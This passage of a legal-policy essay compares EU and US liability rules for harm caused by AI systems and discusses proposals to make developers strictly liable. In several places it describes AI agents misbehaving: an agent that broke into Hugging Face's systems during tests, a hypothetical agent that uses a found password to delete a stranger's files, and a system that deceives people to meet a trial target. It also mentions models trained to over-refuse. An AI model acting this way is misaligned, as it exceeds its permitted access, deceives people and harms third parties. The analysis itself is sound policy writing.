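Suppose the employer's software rejects an applicant because of her age. Under the proposal, if her claim was plausible, she could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about the software, even before suing. The records might show that the employer had carelessly ignored an instruction to check the results for bias. She would still have had trouble proving that this carelessness, rather than something else in the model, led to her rejection. The proposal would have let the court presume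 the connection and left the employer to disprove it.

This addressed the difficulty that an autonomous system's unexplained decision may come between a person's carelessness and the victim's injury. But the proposal did not define fault, and for systems outside the high-risk category the presumption applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove. One recital also excluded damage caused by a human decision when the AI system had only given advice. An employer might have avoided the rules by having a manager click "reject" after the AI recommended it, although Verfassungsblog suggests that courts could have applied them anyway if the AI's advice had substantially shaped the decision.

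The Commission updated its proposed AI liability rules in July 2024, giving more responsibility to companies that deploy AI, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. On February 11, 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog points out that the proposal was already in trouble before US Vice President JD Vance criticized European regulation at an AI summit in Paris, shortly before the announcement. The Parliament's consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary that spring. The Commission formally withdrew it on October 6, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially withdraws 32 legislative proposals* (2025).

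Supporters of the withdrawal thought the proposal added little. Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg and AI Liability* argues that ordinary civil law and the new product rules should suffice. Businesses would not have gained much certainty either, because they would still have needed advice on each country's fault rules. Others defended the decision as a way to reduce regulation and attract investment.

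Axel Voss, the German conservative responsible for the proposal in the Parliament, accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", according to the law firm Wiggin. Verfassungsblog adds that victims who cannot get evidence may not sue, or may settle privately, so nobody learns who was responsible.

Product liability is enough for Lena but not for the job applicant, who was not physically injured and whose prospective employer did not make the software. However, the proposal would have helped only people who already had a claim under national law, so its withdrawal hurt victims less than Voss suggests.

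### What national law still decides

The Directive does not cover money lost without injury or property damage, and this is its largest gap for software agents. A customer cannot claim under it if an agent books the wrong flights or sells their shares at a bad price. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money, and JPMorgan leaves the losses from an AI agent with the customer. A contract may decide who pays, and without one it depends on national law. French law generally compensates financial losses caused by someone's fault, while German law usually does not if the defendant was only careless. The AI Liability Directive would not have changed this, because it dealt mainly with proof.

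Discrimination, invasions of privacy and damage to reputation do not by themselves lead to liability under the Directive either. The publisher in the Munich case over Google's AI summaries had to rely on German law, and would still have to today.

National law also covers most claims against deployers. A hotel that buys and uses a robot is not its manufacturer, so an injured guest who sues the hotel would usually have to prove carelessness. The hotel would become liable as a manufacturer if it presented itself as the maker by putting its own name on the robot, or if it substantially modified the robot and put it back into use. Lena's host is likewise liable only under ordinary German law.

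Companies cannot claim for their own losses under the Directive, which compensates only human beings. Therefore, Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI, even if the intrusion had happened after the new rules took effect.

That intrusion revived the debate about liability. On October 22, 2026, the Socialists in the European Parliament asked the Commission to bring back the AI Liability Directive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody praises an exploding phone charger as innovation, and that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, as the charger's maker would. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models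 can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. The Act may well be enough to make companies take precautions, since the Commission can investigate and fine them. But fines do not compensate victims, and the Act gives them no right to damages. Van Sparrentak wants a new liability law to cover testing and development as well, when a model has usually not reached the market and the product rules do not yet apply.

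## American bills on who answers for AI

On September 29, 2025, a week before the European Commission formally withdrew its AI Liability Directive, US Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced an AI liability bill. They want people to be able to sue over AI as they can over other defective products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compares AI to a toy car. If the car breaks and injures a child, the parents can sue its maker.

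### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would settle whether a chatbot is a product by defining every "artificial intelligence system" as one. The term covers almost any software that makes or supports predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it might include a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

A plaintiff could win against a developer by proving any one of four things, and that it caused the harm:

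- the developer took too little care in designing the system
- the developer took too little care in giving instructions or warnings
- the system did not live up to a specific promise that the developer had made about it
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way

None of these claims requires proof of what the system or anyone at the developer intended. Knowledge matters only to the claim about warnings, which requires only that the developer should have foreseen the risk. The bill also defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in it, so a learned error would count as part of the design even though no engineer chose it.

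A plaintiff claiming a design defect must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For a neural network, this is difficult because it requires proving what a differently trained network would have done. But the plaintiff does not need an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", and a court may infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

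The fourth claim is strict liability, which applies even if the developer took all possible care. The drafting leaves unclear whether the requirement of an alternative design applies to this claim. The requirement refers to "unreasonably dangerous" systems, the term used in the strict claim, but it cross-references the claim for careless design. Strict liability would add little if courts applied the requirement to both claims, but if they applied it only to careless design, most plaintiffs would avoid it by choosing the strict claim.

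The strict claim also depends on the system's condition when the developer sold or distributed it. This suits a product that stays the same after sale, such as a toy car, better than a chatbot that its developer changes every few weeks. The European Union's Directive addresses this by holding manufacturers responsible for later updates.

The American bill, however, covers far more kinds of harm. The AI LEAD Act includes purely financial losses and damage to reputation, which the Directive leaves out, along with emotional distress and highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior". Congress may not be able to provide all of this coverage, since a statute cannot remove the constitutional rule that public figures suing over damage to their reputation must prove actual malice. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, notes that free speech protections for AI companies are legally ambiguous.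 The bill's sponsors included a finding that it does not affect expressive speech, but courts would decide whether that is true.

### When the deployer pays instead

Under the bill, a deployer is liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer did not authorize or expect and that alters the system's purpose or how it works. The misuse provision is the only one in the bill that requires a state of mind, specifically a human's. A deployer that uses the system as the developer intended is generally safe from liability, even if it was careless about checking the results.

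The exception is when the developer cannot pay or is outside the court's jurisdiction. The deployer can then owe, in the developer's place, everything the developer would have owed. Suppose a clinic licenses a scheduling assistant from a start-up, the assistant cancels an urgent appointment, and the patient wins $500,000. If the start-up is solvent and a party to the case, the court must dismiss the clinic on request. If the start-up is bankrupt, the clinic may have to pay the $500,000. It could try to recover the money from the start-up, but would get little if the start-up has no assets.

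This rule protects victims when a developer can't pay damages, and it gives businesses a reason to buy from suppliers with money or insurance. But the bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates a system, including for personal use. Read literally, that definition could make a family liable in place of the bankrupt maker of its home robot. A court might resist that reading, and limiting the rule to commercial deployers would avoid the problem.

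The bill is unclear about how much each party would owe when both contributed to the harm. Each would be "jointly and severally liable" for "the portion of harm" that it caused. "Jointly and severally liable" suggests that a victim could collect the whole award from either party, but "the portion of harm" suggests that each would pay only its own share.

The bill would bar developers and deployers from using contracts or terms of service to waive people's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit their own liability. A clause that sends every complaint to private arbitration would probably be unenforceable. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections.

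Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue, generally within four years of when the victim should have discovered the harm and its cause. Companies are not listed, although the main section's heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer". A company in Hugging Face's position might have to rely on an attorney general to sue.

The bill would also apply to harm from before it became law, if the lawsuit was filed afterward. National Law Review says this raises concerns about due process and fairness, because developers would face claims under rules that did not exist when they made their decisions. The effect would be smaller in states where negligence and product liability law already allowed much the same claim.

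The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, where it remained in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as "introduced" at the end of August. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### California and Colorado

California took a much smaller step in 2025 with AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in a civil case that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Such a rule would have blocked Air Canada's apparent suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, calls the law "a simple but powerful guardrail".

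The law firm Baker Botts describes the California law's prohibition as "narrow but targeted". FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants keep their other defenses and may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The law creates no new claim, so a victim must still prove negligence, a product defect or some other wrong.

The effect of AB 316 depends on how courts separate autonomy from foreseeability. The law bars a developer from arguing that it is not to blame because its agent made the decision, but the developer can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to behave that way. The second argument is often the first in different words, but it depends on evidence about testing and earlier incidents, while the autonomy defense would have ended the inquiry before anyone looked at what the developer did.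 AB 316 also does not specify how jurors should assign the share of fault they would like to give the machine, so a company can still encourage them to give it to the user.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's new AI law on May 14, 2026, to replace a 2024 law that had not yet taken effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies when automated technology materially influences an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. If the decision breaks the state's discrimination laws, a court divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* adds that the developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology for its intended purpose.

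Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the employer 60 percent at fault and the software developer 40 percent. The developer owes $40,000. If the employer had instead chosen whom to hire with software built to schedule interviews, the developer would owe nothing. A developer could try to avoid liability by describing the intended purpose very narrowly, but according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, uses the developer marketed or agreed to in a contract also count as intended.

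The same law firm says the old law imposed joint and several liability. The new law adds none beyond what other law provides, so the applicant is at greater risk of going uncompensated if the employer cannot pay. It also voids contracts that make one party cover another party's liability for that other party's own discrimination, so a powerful software company cannot make a small employer pay its $40,000. Discrimination law still determines whether the applicant must prove intent to discriminate.

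### Rhode Island's human comparison

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), a bill introduced in January 2025, offers a way to prove intent when only a machine acted, which neither California nor Colorado does. A court would ask whether the system's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it. If so, the developer would be strictly liable for the injury.

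When a tort requires a state of mind, the court would ask whether a person taking similar actions in similar circumstances would have had it. If so, the court would presume that the AI system had it too. The developer could present evidence against the presumption, but could not argue that AI systems are incapable of mental states.

This is narrower than Ayres and Balkin's presumption that a program intends every foreseeable consequence. A person who reverses a cart into a pedestrian has usually had an accident, so a court would not presume that a delivery robot doing the same thing meant to hit her. If a robot turned around several times to follow and strike her, the comparison with a person would suggest intent.

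It is less clear what could rebut the presumption. The best evidence might be the system's written reasoning, such as a log showing that an agent mistook a real company's computers for part of a test, but developers can influence what their systems write. The presumption applies to torts that require a state of mind but does not mention crimes, even though the bill makes criminal conduct a basis for liability.

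The rule is much like vicarious liability, with the developer in the employer's place. Unlike Lior's proposal, it would not make the developer pay for harm caused by a delivery robot that braked as carefully as a human courier would.

The 2025 bill had several limits:

- it covered only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some models derived from them
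- it did not cover defamation
- it protected only people who were not using the system, so it would not have helped a misled customer like Jake Moffatt
- it applied only if no user, and no company that had modified the system, intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it

The last condition could have let a developer escape strict liability for a well-known fault it had failed to fix, because users could reasonably anticipate that fault.

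Developers also had two defenses under the bill. They could show that the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or that the injury came from a "capabilities failure", where a system performs worse than its user expected but does nothing that would be wrongful in a person. For example, a developer would not be liable if its medical program missed a tumor that a careful radiologist would also have missed.

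Supporters described the bill as closing a loophole. In a press release from the Rhode Island General Assembly, the law professor Gabriel Weil said that developers and deployers of poorly controlled systems are putting innocent people at risk and that current law does not always hold them accountable.

The 2025 bill did not become law. Its sponsor, Representative Carson, and three colleagues introduced a broader one in February 2026, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It drops the computing threshold and protects users as well as strangers. It also replaces the test of whether a user could have anticipated the conduct with a test of whether the user was negligent. This is an improvement because someone who knows about a risk and takes sensible precautions is not negligent.

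The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed the bill, arguing that a product may contain several models from different teams and that the original developer can see little of how others use its model. This objection is serious for a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, but much less so for one that runs the model on its own servers. LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* records only the bill's introduction, and Ungovr's *Rhode Island* (2026), a mid-year overview, mentions no liability statute among the state's AI laws.

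### Bills that shield developers

The 2026 Rhode Island bill would also take some rights away from victims. It makes the two defenses "absolute" and applies them to claims under existing law as well. Suppose an AI bookkeeper makes as few mistakes as a careful human, but its developer could halve them with a cheap software change. A client might sue today over the defective design, but under this bill the developer could defeat the claim by showing that the system was as careful as a person. Since machines may become much safer than people at some tasks, a human standard could excuse many easily preventable injuries.

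In 2025, Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, proposed a more direct liability shield, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act. It would protect developers from many civil lawsuits if they met certain disclosure requirements, according to NBC News Clone, a site that adapts NBC News reports. The bill covers AI used in medicine, law, finance and similar work, where the professional who relied on the system would remain responsible for mistakes.

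The argument for this arrangement is that a doctor knows the patient and can reject bad advice, provided the developer is honest about the system's weaknesses. For example, a fault might cause expected harm of 100 and cost the developer 30 to fix but only 2 to disclose. With the shield, the developer could disclose the fault, leave it in place and owe nothing. But doctors who expect to pay for the harm would demand a lower price or a safer product, which could still persuade the developer to fix the fault. This works only if doctors understand the disclosure and can tell which patients the fault will affect. If they can't, the shield removes liability from the party best able to prevent the harm.

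### The Senate hearing of September 30, 2026

The shield would do the opposite of what several senators wanted after AI agents broke into outside computers in 2026. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push at a subcommittee hearing to hold both makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

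Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that negligence, product liability and laws against deceptive business practices could already apply. He was less confident about criminal law, because hacking statutes require proof of intent and Congress wrote them with humans in mind. He recommended strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, which might not cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

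The senators disagreed on how to regulate AI, despite talk of a bipartisan push. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the other Republicans mostly stayed closer to President Trump's position and warned about falling behind China, while Democrats concentrated on mandatory safety standards. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly controls its internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Ernst's point is a weaker argument against liability than against a pause, because a company that must pay for damage can keep developing its models.

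The next day, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two rules that would carry civil and criminal liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it had not put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

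The developer's rule would avoid the main problem with prosecuting OpenAI, which is that nobody there seems to have intended the intrusion. OpenAI knew its models could hack because it was testing that ability, so the case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

But that is a negligence standard, and Murphy has said that executives could go to jail. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as covering "reckless" design, which would require awareness of the risk. Any developer of an advanced model should know by now that it can hack, so the version 葉 describes would barely distinguish a criminal from someone who made an unreasonable mistake about security. Negligence is a sound basis for compensating victims, but prison should require at least recklessness.

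On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### An agent that deletes a stranger's files

The rules produce different results in a simple case. An accountant tells an AI agent to free up storage space for her firm. The agent finds a password in a shared folder, uses it to log in to the account of a photographer she has never met, and deletes his archive, which costs him $60,000. Nobody at the developer knew the agent would do this. The developer could have made the agent ask before deleting anything, at little cost.

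| Rule | Who pays the photographer | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The developer | Asking first was a reasonable alternative design |
| California's AB 316 | The developer, the accountant or both | Who was careless, or whether the agent was defective |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Does not apply | The case involves no discrimination |
| Rhode Island, 2025 bill | The developer, if the model is large enough | A person who did this would have committed a tort, and the accountant could not have anticipated it |
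| Rhode Island, 2026 bill | The developer of a model of any size | A person who did this would have committed a tort, and the accountant was not negligent |
| Lummis's bill | The accountant, if she was careless and the shield covers harm to strangers | The developer met the disclosure requirements |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | The developer | It lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known the agent could hack |

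If the developer is bankrupt, the AI LEAD Act would let the photographer collect the full $60,000 from the accountant, even if she was careful. The Rhode Island bills have no such rule, so he would probably get nothing. In California, he could recover his whole financial loss from the accountant only if she was partly at fault.

If the developer had taken every reasonable precaution and no better design existed, the photographer would lose a negligence claim, and his claim under the AI LEAD Act would depend on how a court read its strict liability provision. He could still win under the 2025 Rhode Island bill, because using a stranger's password and destroying his property would be wrongful if a person did it. A person who deliberately destroys someone else's property can owe damages even when he is mistaken about whose it is, so the photographer could win even if the agent took the archive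 for the accountant's old files.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override state rules like these, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the order does not mention product liability. A president also cannot repeal a state law by himself.

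A narrower proposal followed in June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

Ordinary negligence law would probably survive, because it applies to everyone and does not target AI. AB 316 is harder to classify because it covers both users and developers of AI. The Rhode Island bills apply only to developers, but they regulate who pays for harm, not how developers train models. A company facing a large claim would have a strong incentive to argue that such a rule targets development.

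Supporters of an override argue that developers cannot build a different model for each state and will end up following the strictest state's rules. Leake & Andersson count about 100 AI measures enacted in 38 states in 2025. Supporters also fear that this burden will help China. Critics reply that Congress would remove protections without replacing them, and the slow progress of the AI LEAD Act supports their argument. As a compromise, that bill would set a national minimum that states may exceed, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they want.

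Federal pressure has affected state law even without a new federal statute. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the administration's efforts among the concerns that led Colorado to rewrite its law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the new version will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's legal challenge delays it.

In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the administration now says it wants lawsuits rather than new regulations to keep AI safe. At a White House meeting on September 29, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". But a moral commitment gives an injured person no grounds to sue, and experts told reporters that existing American law may not cover rogue agents. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone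 Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflict over who will pay.

Most of the lawsuits the White House has in mind would rely on state law, because negligence and product liability are mainly state matters in the United States. An override of state law broad enough to block those claims would therefore undermine the administration's plan, unless Congress gave victims a federal claim instead.

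## The proposal to hold AI developers strictly liable

Without waiting for Congress, state judges could make AI developers pay for more of the harm their systems cause. American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting, that remain dangerous no matter how carefully people do them. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts should also impose it for the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. A developer would then pay for harm that results from its system's inherent dangers, even if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution.

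Weil, a law professor who supported Rhode Island's bill, thinks negligence law leaves a gap because courts seldom question the activity itself. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects a developer that runs the standard safety tests to escape liability for the same reason. If a criminal gets around a model's safeguards and uses the model to run a huge scam, the victims would probably lose a negligence suit, even if the developer's engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

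### From a flooded mine to section 20

The rule on dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case that the House of Lords decided in 1868. John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself and knew nothing about the shafts, but he had to pay. In the lower court, Mr Justice Blackburn had compared the water to a neighbor's straying cattle. He said that people who bring onto their land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" keep it there at their peril.

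American courts turned this into a rule about activities. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and "highly significant" risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. A judge, rather than a jury, decides whether an activity qualifies.

*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) shows how hard the first condition can be to meet. A tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a rail yard near Chicago, and the railroad that ran the yard sued the chemical's manufacturer for the cleanup costs. A federal appeals court refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable for shipping the chemical. The court reasoned that the leak had probably happened because somebody was careless with the car, so negligence was the right rule.

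That reasoning weakens one argument for applying section 20 to AI. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) calls OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face "a perfect example" of a danger that developers cannot fully remove. But OpenAI had left off its usual filters and restarted its tests without understanding an earlier warning. Better monitoring would have stopped the intrusion, so it is poor evidence of what happens when everyone is careful.

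Weil relies more on the fact that nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably do what its developer intends, so some risk remains after all the known precautions. The Restatement's comments allow a small chance of harm to count as highly significant if the harm would be enormous. But the catastrophes that worry Weil have never happened, so a judge cannot look up how often they occur, as one can for blasting injuries.

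On the second condition, Weil points out that few organizations can afford the computing power to train a frontier model. Under the Restatement, however, an activity can be in common usage even if few parties carry it out. Sending electricity through a town's wires is common because the wires are everywhere, even if only one company does it. A chatbot that much of the public uses seems similar. Weil's argument is stronger for training and for tests of unreleased models, which happen inside a handful of companies. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will probably spread to many more developers, which would make even training and testing harder to call uncommon.

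Section 20 has other limits. It covers only physical harm, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position recover the cost of investigating an intrusion, and Porcaro concedes that courts would have to stretch the rule to cover stolen data or money. Courts tend to apply it to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is arguably using it, but one that publishes a model for download is more like a seller.

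The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would call AI abnormally dangerous if they find it useful. Courts already treat blasting as abnormally dangerous despite its usefulness, and section 20 does not require judges to weigh an activity's value. But many state courts still follow the Restatement (Second), which does. Calo is probably right about how most judges would react, and Weil himself writes that applying the rule to any software project would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation".

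### A model bill for catastrophic harm

A legislature could settle the question by statute. In July 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states. According to the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), developers would be strictly liable if a frontier model caused any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

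- more than about 100 deaths
- serious injury to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. It exempts deployers, users and universities. A developer could not defend itself by saying the model acted on its own.

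These limits address the objection that AI is too varied for a single rule. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, notes that an AI treadmill is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot, and he favors special legislation for activities that could cause a catastrophe. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would also vary the rules by application and harm. By contrast, Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from AI use, without any threshold.

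The families of 60 people killed by a model would have to rely on existing law under the model bill's harm threshold if the model caused no other serious damage, even though its developer might have taken the same risk as one whose model killed 150. The bill's computing threshold could also exclude dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing.

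### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Strict liability alone would do little to deter the worst disasters. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages on top of compensation when the same danger causes a smaller accident, so that developers also pay for the risk of the larger disaster.

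His example is a system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces some people into joining, and the drug makes them ill. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But a system that deceives people to meet a target might do something far worse if it had the chance, and its developer took that risk by releasing it.

Suppose that releasing a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, for an expected cost of $1 million. The same danger also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing an accident small enough for the victims to sue over. If a court would award $100 million in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer expects, before release, to pay an average of $1 million. It then has as much reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe as if it expected to pay for the catastrophe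 itself.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the award to each claimant:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award. N is the expected cost of the catastrophes that nobody could compensate, which is $1 million in the example. CP is the claimant's ordinary damages, and CT is the expected total harm that victims could sue over. If the accident would injure one person and cause $5 million of harm, CT is 1 percent of $5 million, or $50,000. CP divided by CT is then 100, which gives an award of $100 million.

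Weil also describes CT as the harm the system has actually done, but the formula does not work with that definition. CT would be $5 million and the award only $1 million, so the developer would expect to pay $10,000 for a risk that costs society $1 million.

The last part of the formula adjusts for how closely the accident and the catastrophe are connected. If precautions that halve the claimant's expected harm would also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all accidents. If the expected harm came equally from these two kinds of accident, EA would be 0.6, and the award would be about $167 million for the first kind and $33 million for the second, instead of $100 million for each. Developers would gain the most from preventing accidents whose causes could also lead to a catastrophe.

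The scheme works only if accidents are far more common than catastrophes. In the example, there are 10,000 accidents for every catastrophe. If there were only ten, each award would have to be $100 billion. Weil said in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that insurance policies tended to stop at around $10 billion. If warning accidents turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval for new systems, as the United States does for drugs.

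Current law does not allow such awards. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, that courts have never based them on disasters that did not happen. He therefore thinks legislation is more likely to succeed than lawsuits.

A statute would still have to satisfy the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in the example is 20 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. An award for endangering the whole population comes close to doing that. A published formula would at least give companies fair warning of what they might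 owe, and the lack of such warning is one of the Court's objections to very large awards.

### How a court could estimate the risk

Weil expects competing experts to testify about the risk, as they already do about injuries and lost income. The jury would estimate the danger that a reasonable developer would have seen when it trained or released the system. Experts could use the accident to decide which dangers to investigate, but they should not use hindsight to raise or lower their estimates.

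The experts could list the ways a system might cause a catastrophe and run tests on each. One set of tests would estimate the chance that the system was capable of causing a catastrophe in that way, and another the chance that it would do so if it could. If each chance was one in a thousand, the combined chance would be one in a million. Adding up the expected harm from every item would give a minimum estimate of the total, because the experts would probably overlook some dangers.

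These estimates would be very uncertain. Weil told AXRP that juries do not need to be accurate as long as they are not biased in one direction. But even balanced mistakes about tiny probabilities can produce biased awards. If the true risk is one in a million, one jury might estimate it ten times too low, at one in 10 million, and another ten times too high, at one in 100,000. Their awards would be $10 million and $1 billion, for an average of $505 million, about five times the correct award of $100 million.

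In a commentary for LawAI, Weil replies that any program for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size. That is true, but a regulator can require a sensible safety test after deciding only that the danger is serious, while a jury would have to put a monetary value on it.

### Whether negligence would be enough

Ramakrishnan thinks that Weil underestimates negligence law. A court can decide that releasing a product was itself careless if no precaution would have made it safe enough. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company could be negligent for selling a drug that was too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended a model's dangerous behavior by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and he expects that a jury would react badly to that argument. Developers instead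 say that they took reasonable precautions.

Weil is also concerned about causation, because a victim who shows that a careful developer would have run more tests must still prove that those tests would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital mistakenly prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could be certain that the extra dose, rather than the drug itself, was responsible. The appeals court upheld a ruling in her family's favor, reasoning that an overdose is careless because it makes such injuries more likely. This approach helps victims who can identify a careless act, while Weil's rule would also help those whose lawyers find none in the developer's records.

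Strict liability might make developers restrict useful features. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Making the developer pay for the theft would be hard to justify. He also worries about questions on safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm would train its model to refuse far too often.

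Weil would encourage useful AI with subsidies instead of weaker liability. But a general subsidy would not affect whether the developer lets its model answer the medicine question, because the developer would receive the money either way. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers, and Ramakrishnan reasonably doubts that any government could run such a program.

Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities would avoid most of these cases, but the limit would be difficult to apply. An AI system that can attack a power grid by itself clearly seems to qualify. A system that finds flaws in complicated code is a less clear case, since defenders need the same ability to repair them. Ramakrishnan thinks judges would end up weighing each capability's risks and benefits, as they already do in negligence cases.

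*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI to electricity. A power company may be liable if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody sues it when a customer misuses the power. The comparison is weaker for a company that runs its own model. A power company cannot supply a hospital's equipment while refusing to run a criminal's computer, but developers already train models to refuse some requests and accept others. Weil similarly points out that nobody can manufacture a gun that works for self-defense but not for murder.

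### Small developers and open models

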